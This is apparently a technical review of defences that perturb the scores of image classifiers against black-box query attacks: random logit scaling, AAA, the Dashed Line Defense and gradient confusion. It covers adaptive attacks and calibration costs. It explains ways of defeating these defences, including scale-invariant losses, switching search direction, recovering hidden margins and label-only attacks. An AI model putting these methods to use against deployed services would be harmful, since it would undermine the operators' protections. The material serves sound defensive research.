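In the paper's threat model, the service returns logits scaled by a random factor. An attacker could cancel that factor within each query by using Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio as the loss, because the ratio ignores the scale of the logits. If the service returned probabilities instead, a very large factor could make the small ones round to zero, which would prevent the cancellation. The paper's main test of an adapting attacker used averaging, which removes the same noise much more slowly.

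### The Dashed Line Defense

Attackers can average away noise that changes with every query, so some defenders change the scores by a fixed rule. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the slope in each one. With intervals of width 6, its linear version returns a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2, so an attacker who lowers the margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise. The predicted label stays the same. An attacker can respond by looking for higher losses, so a second version adds a sine wave that makes the returned loss rise in some places and fall in others.

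*Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, tests both versions against an attacker who switches between lowering and raising the loss whenever progress stalls. It then proposes a rule intended to mislead both kinds of step. Let $w$ be the width of the intervals and $r$ the distance between the true margin and the bottom of its interval. The returned margin, measured from the same point, is either

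$$hw + (1 - h)\,r \qquad \text{or} \qquad hw - h\,r$$

where $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. On the first branch the returned margin falls when the true margin does, and on the second it rises. Narrow strips of the interval alternate between the two. With the published settings, $w = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, the branch changes every 0.12.

| True margin | Returned margin |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 5.23 |
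| 4.7 | 0.39 |
| 4.6 | 5.02 |

The predicted label stays the same because the defender changes only the top class's score and keeps it the highest. Differences in the returned loss become mostly uninformative, since an improvement of 0.1 in the true loss can raise the returned loss by nearly 5. A search that reaches the image with a true margin of 5.0 gets stuck unless a single step takes it into the next interval, because every better image in the same interval has a returned margin above 0.30.

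The paper proves that if each step changes the margin by less than $\epsilon$, a standard search succeeds against a randomised version of the rule with probability at most $p^{\lfloor (w - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$, where $p$ is the chance of the first branch. With $p = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this bound is 0.05%, but the measured rate on a WideResNet-50 is 27.7%. The proof assumes small steps and a starting margin of at least $w$, but Square Attack begins by changing the whole image.

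The experiments used Square Attack with four rules for accepting a change, on 1,000 ImageNet images with at most 2,500 queries each. The table gives success rates for the WideResNet-50, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Rule for accepting a change | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only lower losses | 98.4% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
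| Also keep half of the worse images | 63.6% | 29.2% | 44.2% | 35.2% |
| Simulated annealing | 41.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.1% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 94.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 28.1% |

Switching direction removes much of AAA's protection but has almost no effect on the newer defence. *Random Logit Scaling* reports the same weakness in AAA's sine version. A similar attack raised Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 45.8% to 81.4%, although the average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

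Simulated annealing, which accepts worse images with a probability that falls over time, was the best of the four rules against the Dashed Line Defense. Its success rate was 39.1%, close to the 41.9% it reached with no defence. At the starting temperature it accepts a loss that is 5 higher about 82% of the time, so it makes little use of the loss with or without the defence. Random squares alone may therefore achieve roughly the same 39.1%.

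All these tests used Square Attack, so they don't show how the rule affects gradient estimation. If the probes cover several strips, the average slope has the correct sign and is about a fifth of the true slope. But the jumps between branches are far larger than the changes the attacker wants to measure.

The rule also has a weakness that none of the four searches tests. The first branch returns values in the top 70% of each interval and the second returns values in the bottom 30%, so their outputs coincide only at the point where the ranges meet. Anyone who knew $w$ and $h$ could in principle tell which branch produced a returned margin and recover the true one. The paper argues that the attacker can't tell the branches apart, but this is true only while $w$ and $h$ remain secret.

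### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, also changes the scores by a fixed rule, but chooses the change separately for each image. The defender has full access to the classifier, so can compute how each logit responds to each input value. The defender uses these slopes to work out which weights on the logits would point an attacker away from the true gradient, then runs an optimiser to search for a nearby set of probabilities whose implied weights are as close to these as possible. If the new probabilities would change the predicted label, the defender swaps two of them to restore it. This adds about 15% to the time per query.

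The defender aims to make the true and implied gradients point in opposite directions, but the measured angles are smaller than 180 degrees. The average angle ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees for ten ImageNet images and stayed around 25 to 28 degrees during an attack on CIFAR-10. One reason is that the defender can change the sizes of the weights in the probability margin but not their signs. The defender treats the returned probabilities as an ordinary softmax output, and the margin of any such output has a positive weight on the leading class and a negative weight on its strongest rival.

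For accept-or-reject searches, the paper proves a lower limit on the chance of a wrong decision. For very small steps, the limit is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two losses. This gives 16% for an angle of 28 degrees and 28% for 50 degrees. A correction for curvature lowers the limit, and it grows with the step size and the number of input values. For a 32×32 colour image, if both losses have a curvature of 1 and a gradient of length 10, the limit for 28 degrees falls to zero once the step exceeds about 0.0006.

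The effect in the experiments is larger than expected from these angles. The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with at most 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.05 on the largest change.

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Noise on the logits | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
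| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

An attacker who followed a direction 28 degrees off course would still make 88% of the ideal progress on a linear loss, so the angle alone doesn't seem enough to stop two thirds of Square Attack's runs. The attack's successful runs under gradient confusion averaged only 11 queries, which suggests that the search got stuck almost immediately. One possible reason is that the defender solves a new optimisation problem for every image, so the returned loss may jump between neighbouring images much as it does under the Dashed Line Defense. The paper acknowledges that its angle measurements don't establish what causes the protection.

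The advantage also depends on the classifier. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, Square Attack succeeded on 97.9% of images when the model had no defence, 33.8% when it used gradient confusion and 26.7% when it used AAA.

### Attackers who adapt

The standard response to random scores is to submit each image several times and average the results. Averaging $M$ queries divides the noise variance in the gradient estimate by $M$. Making the probes $c$ times larger divides it by $c^2$ without extra queries, as long as the loss stays roughly linear over that distance. Qin and colleagues' results for NES on ImageNet are consistent with this. NES failed on 69% of images with a smoothing radius of 0.001 and ten repeats, even with ten times the usual budget. It failed on 24.5% when the radius and the number of repeats were both tuned, though the two tests may have used different networks.

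For gradient estimates, the extra queries are better used to test $M$ new directions than to repeat one direction $M$ times, since repeating reduces only the noise, while new directions also reduce the error from sampling too few. Under a fixed budget, repeating queries raised NES's failure rate from 76.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet but helped slightly on CIFAR-10. Accept-or-reject searches gain more from repeated queries because each decision depends on a single comparison. With ten repeats, Square Attack's failure rate fell from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet.

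With enough repeats, the averaged losses converge to those of a smoothed classifier, and the variance due to the defender's noise disappears. In practice, the query budget limits how much averaging can help. Qin and colleagues argue that the benefit is limited however many repeats the attacker makes, because their bound keeps a term proportional to $\nu^4/\sigma^2$. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the remaining term comes from the way they derived the bound.

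Random logit scaling withstood averaging better than input noise did. Averaging over ten repeats raised Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 40.5% to 55.5% with scaling between 0.5 and 10, and from 56.8% to 82.7% with input noise of 0.01. Scaling between 0.5 and 1,000 kept the rate at 42.5%.

Averaging repeated queries does not help against a defence that alters scores by a fixed rule, because every repeat returns the same scores. On ViT-B/16 under gradient confusion, Square Attack succeeded on 24.0% of images with ten repeats and on 30.1% with direction switching. The paper presents 30.1% as the worst case, but ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%, so neither adaptation was a harder test of the defence. An attack designed around how the defender chooses the probabilities might do better.

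Random logit scaling, AAA, the Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion are designed to leave the predicted label unchanged, so they don't protect against label-only attacks. An attacker who can make millions of queries can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack instead.

### The cost to honest users

A confidence score should indicate how likely a prediction is to be correct. When a well-calibrated classifier's top probability is 0.8, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. *Random Logit Scaling* measured this error on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

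| Defence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| AAA, sine | 2.2% |
| Noise on the logits | 2.6% |
| Noise on the input, 0.01 | 3.0% |
| Noise on the input, 0.02 | 4.5% |
| Scaling between 0.5 and 10 | 4.0% |
| Scaling between 0.5 and 1,000 | 4.5% |

AAA improves calibration because calibration is one of the goals it optimises for. Random scaling worsens calibration partly because the average factor is well above 1, which inflates most confidence scores. With factors of up to 1,000, nearly every top probability is close to 100%. The calibration error then equals the share of wrong predictions, which for this classifier is also 4.5%. An honest user learns little more from such scores than from the label alone.

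The Dashed Line Defense changes the margin by at most $w$, but a change of 6 in logits is large. With logits of 8, 3 and 1, the true margin is 5 and the top probability is 99.2%, but the defended service would return 54%. If the first logit fell to 7.9, the true probability would barely change, yet the service would return 99.4%.

Gradient confusion has no published calibration error. On 1,000 ImageNet images, its absolute changes to the probabilities summed to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. The 0.58 average exceeds the intended maximum of 0.5, possibly because the defender rescales the probabilities after the optimiser applies that limit.
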